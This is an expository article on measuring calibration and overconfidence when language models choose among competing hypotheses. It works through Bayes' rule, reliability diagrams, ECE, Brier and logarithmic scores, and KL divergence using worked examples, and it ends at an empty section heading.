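# Calibration and Overconfidence When Language Models Choose Among Hypotheses

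## Choosing one hypothesis and spreading probability over several

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and overconfident if it falls on only half of them. The same standard applies to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and picking one. People ask these models which disease fits a set of symptoms, what caused a fault, or who will win an election, and the evidence is often consistent with more than one answer.

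A hypothesis is a candidate answer, explanation or prediction, and it is compatible with the evidence if the evidence does not rule it out. When several hypotheses are compatible, a model can choose one or spread probability over all of them. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the other.

### Bayes' rule and a late parcel

The usual standard for how far evidence should change beliefs comes from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. The first is that degrees of belief in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. The second is that, when evidence arrives, a reasoner should assign zero to every possibility incompatible with it and multiply the other degrees of belief by a common factor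 so that they sum to 1 again.

Most hypotheses do not settle whether a given piece of evidence will turn up. They only make it more or less probable. For them the two norms lead to Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes as the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability we should assign to the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

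Suppose a parcel from abroad is three days late. Either customs is holding it, the carrier has mislaid it, or the warehouse never sent it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. The customer then sees that the tracking page has not changed for two days. A stalled page has probability 0.5 if customs has the parcel, 0.3 if the carrier has mislaid it and 0.2 if the warehouse never sent it. Multiplying each likelihood by one third gives 0.167, 0.100 and 0.067, which add up to 0.333. Dividing each product by that total gives posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

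The posterior probabilities equal the likelihoods here only because the priors are equal and the likelihoods happen to sum to 1. Likelihoods of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 would have produced the same posterior, since only their ratios matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The probability of customs rises from one third to one half, even though a stalled page had only a 50% chance under customs, because it was less likely under the other two explanations.

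Priors matter just as much. If customs had started at 0.2 and the other two at 0.4 each, customs would have been at 0.33 after the same stalled page, and the carrier would have been the most probable at 0.40. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent set of priors, while objective Bayesians also require equal probabilities unless there is a reason against them, a long-disputed rule called the Principle of Indifference. So we need an agreed prior to say that a model is more confident than its evidence warrants. An experimenter who builds the problem can supply one. Real-world questions may not have one, in which case we can compare the model's confidence with how often it is right.

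### Three responses with the same favourite

Imagine three responses to the parcel problem.

| Explanation | Posterior | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs is holding it | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The carrier mislaid it | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The warehouse never sent it | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

All three responses rank customs as most probable. Response B gives the posterior probabilities. Response A sets the odds of customs against the carrier at about 32 to 1, when the evidence supports odds of 5 to 3. Response C gives the correct probability only for customs. It makes the warehouse nine times as probable as the carrier, when the carrier should be ahead by 3 to 2.

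The difference shows when customs confirms that it never had the parcel. Setting the probability of customs to zero and rescaling the other two gives B 0.6 for the carrier and 0.4 for the warehouse. A ends up with the same numbers, because its probabilities for those two explanations were far too small but in the right ratio. C ends up with 0.1 and 0.9, so the customer calls the wrong company. A check on top-answer calibration, which looks only at the probability of the chosen answer, detects A's error but misses C's. C lacks full-distribution calibration, which concerns the probabilities of all the hypotheses together. Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise each error.

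If the customer wants one guess, customs is still the best one, and it would be even at a probability well under one half, as long as no other explanation was likelier. Always naming the likeliest explanation in cases like this gives the right answer 50% of the time, compared with only 38% (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) for picking at random in proportion to the posterior.

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) explain what makes a guess reasonable using the example of Latif, who got into four law schools. Past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, to Harvard 30%, to Stanford 20% and to NYU 12%. "Yale" is a fine guess about where Latif will go, though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is also fine. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess because it leaves out Harvard but includes two less likely schools, even though at 70% it is slightly more probable than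 "Yale or Harvard" at 68%. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness, since a narrower answer is more informative but more likely to be wrong. People may weigh these differently, so a guess may name one school or several, but it must not leave out a school that is more likely than one it includes.

The wording of the question also matters. If Yale is the likeliest of several places Latif might go, but less than 50% likely, "Yale" is a reasonable answer to "Where will he go?", while "no" is the better answer to "Will he go to Yale?" *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats this as a real conflict, since a best guess should be the likeliest answer but one's guesses should also be consistent with each other. A language model's guess shows which hypothesis it favors but very little about how strongly, so nobody can identify overconfidence from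 the choice alone. Overconfidence appears in the probability the model gives its choice, or in actions that treat the other hypotheses as ruled out, such as paying a customs broker before anyone has called the warehouse.

### One unknown answer, several valid answers, no supportable answer

The parcel has one true explanation, but nobody knows it yet. In such a case, a good response includes every hypothesis that fits the evidence, gives each roughly its posterior probability, and names the most probable one if someone asks for a guess. It also identifies evidence that would distinguish the hypotheses, which here could come from a call to customs.

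Other questions have several valid answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) contrast "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?", where only acetaminophen is right, with a request for an over-the-counter headache drug, where acetaminophen and ibuprofen are both right. In the second case, a model can justifiably be almost certain that each drug is a right answer, and the two confidences need not sum to 1 because the answers do not exclude one another. The model can respond well by giving any valid answer with high confidence or by listing several. Spreading its answers over the two drugs does not mean that it is uncertain.

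Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis does not change the prior, so a model that must choose among four options and has no reason to prefer any should put 25% on each. If it doesn't have to choose, it should decline to answer or ask for the missing information. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test that gave 15 models and one human the same questions, includes a category of "unknowable" questions. The models treated their answers to these as guesses and mostly reported 25% confidence, but they were right far more often than that, so their reports were underconfident. Presumably some of the questions contained more usable clues than the label suggests, and the 25% reports did not reflect them.

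*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a common division of uncertainty into reducible, which comes from what the model does not know, and irreducible, which comes from ambiguity in the question. It recommends looking things up or further training for the reducible kind and abstention for the irreducible kind. But it puts questions with several valid answers in the irreducible category, along with questions that leave out needed context, and abstention is the wrong advice when several answers are valid. For example, a model should name a drug when someone with a headache asks for one, even if several would work.

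### How to get a confidence out of a language model

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to one particular answer being correct. Researchers extract it in five main ways.

Token probability comes directly from the network, where a token is a word or part of one. In a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer begins and divides each by their total so that they sum to 1. The largest is the confidence. For a longer answer, the natural measure is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer (four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66), so many researchers use the geometric mean, which stays at 0.9 in this example. A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before it answers, and the product then also depends on that working, as the formula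 in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) makes explicit. After several paragraphs that conclude in favour of customs, the word "customs" is nearly certain to come next, however uncertain the answer was at the start.

P(True) requires a second step, in which the researcher shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

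Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) includes the model's proposed answer and requests a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Dividing the score by 100 gives a probability. This method works with any model, including commercial ones that do not expose their token probabilities.

To measure sampling agreement, the researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. The confidence is the most frequent answer's share of the samples, so an answer that appears in 7 samples out of 10 has a confidence of 0.7.

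Finally, models express confidence in words such as "certainly", "probably" and "I think it may be". These are the signals readers see, and converting them into probabilities requires knowing how people interpret them. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten people in each of seven languages to mark lower and upper bounds on the probability the model seemed to assign to its answer. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide for English speakers and 29 for Hindi speakers. Japanese speakers read confident phrases as less confident than speakers of the other languages did. A hedge therefore corresponds to a range of probabilities that varies by language.

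### Why the measures disagree

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, describes a case where a model gave the correct option A a token probability of 80% but stated 65% confidence in option D. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence expressed in words with internal signals across 10 tasks and 30 models and found only weak agreement from one question to the next. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the reported confidence but did not bring it closer to the internal signals.

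Part of the disagreement arises because sampling agreement counts every difference between answers as doubt. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, 18 of 20 samples are correct for both headache questions. All 18 say acetaminophen for the Tylenol question, so agreement is 0.9. For the drug request, 6 say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen, so confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3. The same thing happened with real models. As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, while its sampling agreement fell from 51% to 36%. Its stated confidence fell only from 95% to 92% and was far too high throughout.

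Token probability has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time, worse than stated confidence at 70%. With the original prompt, it did so 76% of the time, better than stated confidence. Whether a paper finds token probability or stated confidence superior may therefore depend on the prompt it used.

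It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes between a model reading the number off the same signals that produced the answer's tokens and making a separate, richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives evidence that stated confidence also reflects the model's commitment to its answer. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose between passing it to a user and replying "I don't know". The earlier rating predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities showed no consistent difference of this kind. After Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence and token probabilities had in common, the remainder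 of the stated confidence still predicted the choice but predicted correctness at close to chance. Four reasoning models showed the same dissociation between ratings and correctness. On this account, a stated 95% for customs is closer to a prediction that the model will stand by its answer than to a probability that the answer is correct.

Terranova and colleagues tested four of the measures (all but P(True)) on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language, using 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by sampling agreement, hedging words, and stated numbers. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five, and the verbal measures sometimes gave the chosen answer a probability below 25%, which is incoherent because the most likely of four options must have at least 25%. The ranking depends on the question format, since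 hedging words did better than token probability when the team removed the options and let a subset of the models answer freely. These models are small and medium-sized, and the ranking may differ for the largest ones. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also affects some measures more than others.

One can also test whether a model's confidence changes with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on questions with no evidence, good evidence, irrelevant evidence and evidence altered to conflict with the truth. Good evidence raised confidence. Irrelevant evidence should not change confidence, but on science questions it lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 85% to 71%. With conflicting evidence on arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy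 fell from 8% to 2%. Both models are old, so these figures are no guide to current systems, but the design is still good because it measures the change in confidence instead of relying on a single reading.

### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence from uncertainty, which people often confuse. Confidence estimates the probability that one specific answer to a question is correct. Uncertainty measures how widely the model's belief spreads over all the possible answers to that question. Confidence is useful for deciding whether to accept an answer, and uncertainty for deciding whether to trust the model on the question at all or to let it look something up.

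Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three share it equally. In the parcel example, response A has an entropy of 0.33 bits, B has 1.49 and C has 1.23. B and C have the same confidence in customs but different uncertainty. A response can also have the right entropy but assign the wrong probabilities to individual hypotheses. Swapping B's probabilities for the carrier and the warehouse would leave its confidence in customs and its entropy unchanged, but both swapped probabilities would be wrong.

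Confidences must also form a probability distribution, summing to 100%, to show how belief is divided among mutually exclusive hypotheses. In another example from *Instinct vs. Reflection*, the token-based confidences for four options are 80%, 70%, 60% and 90%, which total 300%, so they can serve only as separate judgements of the four answers.

Hu and colleagues propose that many familiar failures of language models are forms of miscalibration, and they sort these failures into four kinds by which two things should match.

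| Kind | What is off | What it should match | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The outcomes a model samples | A distribution that the prompt specifies | Picking 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | Confidently counting two Rs in "strawberry" |
| Distributional | The range of outputs | The range of valid responses | Reducing a Black character's speech to a few stock expressions |
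| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence, or of the value of an action | Actual success or usefulness | Spending a thousand tokens of reasoning on 2 + 3 |

Response A is a clear case of semantic miscalibration. A model that answered every request for a headache drug with ibuprofen would instead have a distributional problem, because it leaves out other valid answers. Response C is harder to classify. It does not fit the distributional category well, because no prompt told it to sample at given rates and the explanations it misjudges are not equally valid alternatives. Its probability for the chosen answer is also right, so it counts as semantic miscalibration only if the probability on each losing hypothesis is treated as a separate claim. The usual tests check only the chosen answer.

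The scheme works best on premature closure, which means committing to a conclusion without enough information. When a model settles on a diagnosis too early, high confidence in a wrong diagnosis is a semantic fault, and failing to recognise that it would be better to ask the patient a question than to answer is a metacognitive fault. The two can occur separately. For example, a model may report low confidence but answer anyway because its training favours responsiveness, and better calibration would not fix that. Hu and colleagues suggest testing models on matched pairs of cases, one answerable and one with too little information, and recording both the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks or abstains.

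The paper calls its framework "diagnostic rather than causal". It accepts that the four kinds overlap and could be divided differently, and it does not claim that miscalibration is the sole root of the failures it lists. Elsewhere it makes a stronger claim. In reply to the objection that these are four separate problems, it says that all four share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that lasting progress has to target this root. One of its own examples is evidence against a single deficit, because the model states the right probability and fails only when it has to sample. After reading that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the model correctly states 70% when asked, but it does not produce heads at that rate when asked to toss the coin.

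## How calibration is measured

One answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. Researchers therefore compare confidence with results over a whole set of questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, a model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

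*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) shows how calibrated probabilities can be used directly to make decisions. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does four times as much harm as ignoring a right one. The best policy is then to act only when the answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. If a model states 90% for answers that are right only 75% of the time, a user who follows this policy will act on answers she should have ignored.

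### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and plots one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

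The method comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues draw a diagram from 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of those occasions (53%). That point lies above the diagonal, as do most of the others, so the forecast chances of rain were generally a little too low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

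ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

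ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports signed overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.67, so signed overconfidence is 0.11, the same as the ECE, because the model is overconfident at both levels. If 28 of the 40 answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 22, the model would have been underconfident there by 0.10. The ECE would have risen to 0.13, while signed overconfidence would have fallen to 0.05 because the errors at the two levels partly cancel.

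### Bins and sample size

Real confidences take many values, so the researcher must choose the bins, and the choice affects the result. Wide bins hide errors. In the variant with 28 right answers, putting all 100 answers in a single bin gives an ECE of 0.05 instead of 0.13. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, that if the bins stay fixed, the estimate converges to a value at or below the true calibration error as the number of answers grows without limit.

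Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because with few answers in each bin, chance can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers in a bin, all at 0.7 confidence, seven should be right on average, but chance will often make it six or eight. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is about 0.11, as large as the ECE of the overconfident model above. With a thousand answers in the bin, it would be about 0.01. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance gaps do not cancel across bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers in 15 bins each time, and ECE was consistently large.

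The size of this bias also differs between models. Ten answers from a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 0.02 at 0.99 confidence, compared with 0.11 at 0.7. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore warn against ranking models by their raw ECEs. They recommend simulating the results a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences, and checking whether the observed error is larger than chance would produce. In the 100-answer example, a calibrated model would get 45 or fewer of the 60 answers at 0.9 right less than once in a thousand trials, and 22 or fewer of the 40 answers at 0.6 right roughly three times in ten. The example is therefore good evidence of overconfidence at 0.9 but almost none at 0.6.

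Papers use different bins. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 10 for language models, and Michael and colleagues used 10 plus one for answers given exactly 100%. Language models tend to state round numbers, so moving a boundary from just below 0.9 to just above it can put a large share of the answers in a different bin.

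Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. When they used each measure to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers, their version led to the best method in seven cases and the usual ECE in three. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test questions, so with eight times as many questions, the best number of bins only doubles and the remaining bias roughly halves.

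### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even when measured perfectly, ECE does not show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the model in the example had stated 0.67 for all 100 answers, its ECE would have been zero, since 67 were right, but the user could not have told from those numbers which answers to check. Meteorologists have long known this problem. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that always forecasting the long-run frequency of rain is reliable but not very informative.

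Researchers therefore often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The example has 67 right and 33 wrong answers, which make 2,211 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 18 = 810 pairs. Another 1,071 pairs are tied and count as half each, which adds 535.5. AUROC is therefore 1,345.5 / 2,211, or 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the model that always states 0.67.

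AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model had stated 0.99 instead of 0.9 and 0.98 instead of 0.6, its AUROC would still have been 0.61, but its ECE would have been 0.32. A model with a high AUROC and a high ECE therefore has poorly calibrated confidences that still rank its answers usefully. Such a model is often easy to recalibrate, because a correction can change the confidences without changing their order.

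### The Brier score

The Brier score takes both calibration and discrimination into account, where discrimination means separating right answers from wrong ones. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and what happened. For a single answer with confidence c, the score is

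(c − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. An answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Averaged over the 100 answers of the example, the score is 0.226.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose the answer is right with probability q and the model states c. Then the expected score is

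q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the model's stated probability, c. The other term is a square, which is smallest only when c = q.

Without the square, the Brier score would no longer reward forecasters for reporting their true confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer is right with probability 0.7 and is scored on the absolute distance between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected distance of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, identify the same fault in the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely outcome. A model trained on such a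 score would learn to be overconfident, which is why training rewards based on the Brier score have attracted interest.

The same identity also splits the score into parts. Among answers with the same stated confidence c, of which a share a are right, the average Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The 60 answers at 0.9 average 0.0225 + 0.1875 = 0.21, and the 40 at 0.6 average 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.25. Weighting each part by the number of answers gives

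0.226 = 0.0145 + 0.2115

The 0.0145 is the calibration loss, which would be zero if the model had stated 0.75 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.6. The remaining 0.2115 depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. If they did not separate them at all, this part would be 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2211, so the model's discrimination lowers it by 0.0096.

That improvement is smaller than the 0.0145 that overconfidence adds to the score. A model that stated 0.67 every time would therefore get a better score, 0.2211, than the model in the example, even though its stated confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score penalises a lack of discrimination, but a more discriminating model can still score worse, so it helps to report the parts of the score as well as the total.

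Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits into three terms, for any finite number of alternatives. The first measures how uncertain the outcome was to begin with, the second subtracts a reward for discrimination, and the third adds a penalty for miscalibration. When one model is better calibrated and another discriminates better, the theory doesn't determine which will have the better total score.

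### Scoring a distribution over several hypotheses

Brier's original score covers any number of mutually exclusive hypotheses. The forecaster gives each hypothesis j a probability p_j, and the score is

Σ (p_j − y_j)²

where y_j is 1 for the hypothesis that turns out true and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 for certainty in the truth to 2 for certainty in a falsehood. On a yes-or-no question it counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it is double the single-answer score. Some papers use one convention and some the other, and their numbers are not comparable until one of them is doubled or halved.

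Brier illustrated the score with ten forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the true hypothesis:

−log₂ p_true

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of 1 bit if the forecaster assigned the true hypothesis a probability of 0.5, 2 bits if 0.25, and an infinite penalty if zero. This score is also strictly proper. It ignores how the forecaster divided the remaining probability, but any hypothesis can turn out to be the true one, so over many cases it heavily penalizes a forecaster who neglects a hypothesis that is sometimes true.

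Both scores apply to the three responses to the late parcel, of which Response B matches the posterior. A fourth, Response D, rules out the warehouse too early and divides its probability between the other two explanations in proportion to their probabilities.

| Response | Customs | Carrier | Warehouse | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.928 | 2.683 |
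| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.620 | 1.485 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.745 | 2.027 |
| D | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.681 | infinite |

For a posterior with probabilities q_j, the expected Brier score is Σ(p_j − q_j)² plus 1 − Σq_j². The second term is 0.62 here, and no response can have a lower expected score because the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Response B scores 0.62. Response A scores 0.308 more, mostly because it puts too much probability on customs. Response C scores 0.125 more, all of it from its probabilities for the carrier and the warehouse.

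These are averages over many parcels of the same kind. On any one parcel, A has an even chance of scoring much better than B. If customs has the parcel, A scores 0.004 and B scores 0.38. If either of the other explanations is true, A scores more than 1.8. Judging a model on a few questions can therefore reward overconfidence, even with a proper score.

D is the second-best response by the Brier score, after B, but the worst by the logarithmic score, because one parcel in five never left the warehouse and D gave that a probability of zero. Neither ranking is a mistake. The Brier score measures the distance between probabilities, and moving one from 0.2 to 0 is a small change. The logarithmic score measures ratios, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The logarithmic score is the better choice if the error to avoid is wrongly ruling something out.

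Accuracy could not distinguish the four responses, because they all name customs. Gneiting and Raftery show that accuracy is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, which means a forecaster cannot score better by lying than by being honest, but may score equally well.

### Calibration of the top answer, of each class and of the full distribution

With several hypotheses, "calibrated" can mean at least three things, and papers often do not specify which. Vaicenavicius and colleagues set out the definitions and show how a model can meet one but fail another.

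Top-answer calibration requires that, among all the cases in which the model gives its top answer a probability of 50%, that answer is true half the time. ECE usually measures this kind of calibration for language models, and the statistical literature calls it confidence calibration. A model that gave Response C to many parcels like this one would meet this requirement.

Per-class calibration applies to each hypothesis separately. Among the parcels for which the model gives the warehouse a 45% probability, the warehouse should be to blame 45% of the time, and the same should hold for every other hypothesis and percentage. Response C fails because the warehouse is to blame for only 20% of those parcels. This definition suits hypotheses that recur from case to case, such as causes of delay or diseases, better than it suits the options in exam questions, since option B on one question is unrelated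 to option B on the next.

Full-distribution calibration is the strictest. For every set of probabilities p that the model gives, and every hypothesis j,

P(hypothesis j is true | the model states p) = p_j

A model can be calibrated on its top answer and on each class separately, yet still give sets of probabilities that don't match the true frequencies. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in some cases, when the true frequencies are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In an equal number of other cases, it gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, when the true frequencies are 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The first class gets 10% in both groups and occurs 10% of the time on average, so the model passes a calibration check on that class. But the class is twice as likely as stated in the first group and never occurs in the second. The full example has six such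 predictions, whose errors cancel out for every class and for the top answer.

A model that meets the full definition also meets the other two. Those two cannot be ranked by strictness, since Silva Filho and colleagues construct a rare case in which a model is calibrated on every class but not on its top answer.

The probabilities of the lower-ranked hypotheses matter whenever an action depends on them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose camera system is 90% sure that the road ahead is empty. How the car should drive may depend heavily on whether the other 10% is assigned to a person or an animal, which top-answer calibration does not take into account.

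*Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) says that researchers almost never use the full-distribution definition of calibration because it is too hard to compute. Checking it directly requires many cases in which the model gave nearly the same set of probabilities. If a model states probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, there are 66 possible sets for three hypotheses, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Few tests have enough questions to fill a bin for each set. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a separate classifier to predict the true class from the model's stated probabilities. If the classifier's predictions differ systematically from the stated probabilities, the model is miscalibrated. This method needs data to train the classifier, and a poor classifier biases the estimate.

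The Brier and logarithmic scores are more practical. They evaluate the whole distribution without bins, and Response C's faults worsen both scores. But a score alone does not show how much of the loss comes from miscalibration and how much from questions that are hard for anyone.

### When the tester knows more than the outcome

All of these measures depend on which answers proved right. Experimenters who design the problem themselves may also know the exact posterior, in which case they can compare the model's probabilities with it case by case, without averaging over many outcomes.

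The usual measure for this comparison is the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For a posterior q and a model's distribution p,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_j × log₂(q_j / p_j)

The divergence between the model's distribution and the posterior is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. It equals the model's expected logarithmic score minus the posterior's expected score. Response A's divergence is 2.683 − 1.485 = 1.198 bits, and Response C's is 0.542 bits. The matching quantity for the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the two distributions, which is 0.308 for A and 0.125 for C.

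KL divergence is not symmetric. The formula above, the forward divergence, weights each hypothesis by the probability it should have, so it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a hypothesis the evidence still supports. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), weights each hypothesis by the probability the model gave it. Response D gives the warehouse zero probability, so its forward divergence is infinite, but its reverse divergence is only 0.32 bits.

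The opposite mistake is keeping a hypothesis that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose customs confirms that it never had the parcel, so the correct probabilities are 60% for the carrier and 40% for the warehouse, but a model still gives customs 10%, the carrier 54% and the warehouse 36%. The forward divergence is only 0.15 bits, but the reverse divergence is infinite. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose the forward direction for a test of scientific reasoning. They say that discarding a valid hypothesis too early is arguably worse in science than being slow to discard an invalid one. The forward direction is also the right one for detecting premature closure.

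An infinite penalty would make any average that included it infinite, so Filbry and colleagues raise any probability below one in a million to that value and then rescale. D's forward divergence is 3.26 bits with this floor, but would have been 1.27 bits with a floor of one in a thousand. If a model often assigns zero to hypotheses that are still possible, its average divergence therefore depends partly on the floor, and researchers should report how often such zeros occur.

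### Checking that the numbers are probabilities

All of these scores for several hypotheses assume that the model's probabilities sum to 100%. Testing this requires neither outcomes nor a posterior.

Filbry and colleagues use a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, to explain the fault. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. It should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the other. It pays 1.10 for the pair and gets back 1. They also check whether a model gives a broader event a lower probability than a narrower one it contains. For example, a film cannot be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than a rating of at least 90%. They ask for related probabilities both within one chat and in separate chats, because a model that can see its earlier numbers has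 an easier task.

Many researchers rescale probabilities that do not sum to 1. Michael and colleagues, for example, divide each probability by the total. This is necessary for scoring, but it can hide overconfidence. The four confidences from *Instinct vs. Reflection* (80%, 70%, 60% and 90%) would become about 27%, 23%, 20% and 30%, so a model that was 90% sure of its choice would appear to be 30% sure. It is better to report the original totals as well. A total of 100% does not show that the probabilities are accurate, since all four responses to the parcel problem sum to 100%.

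### Coverage of valid answers

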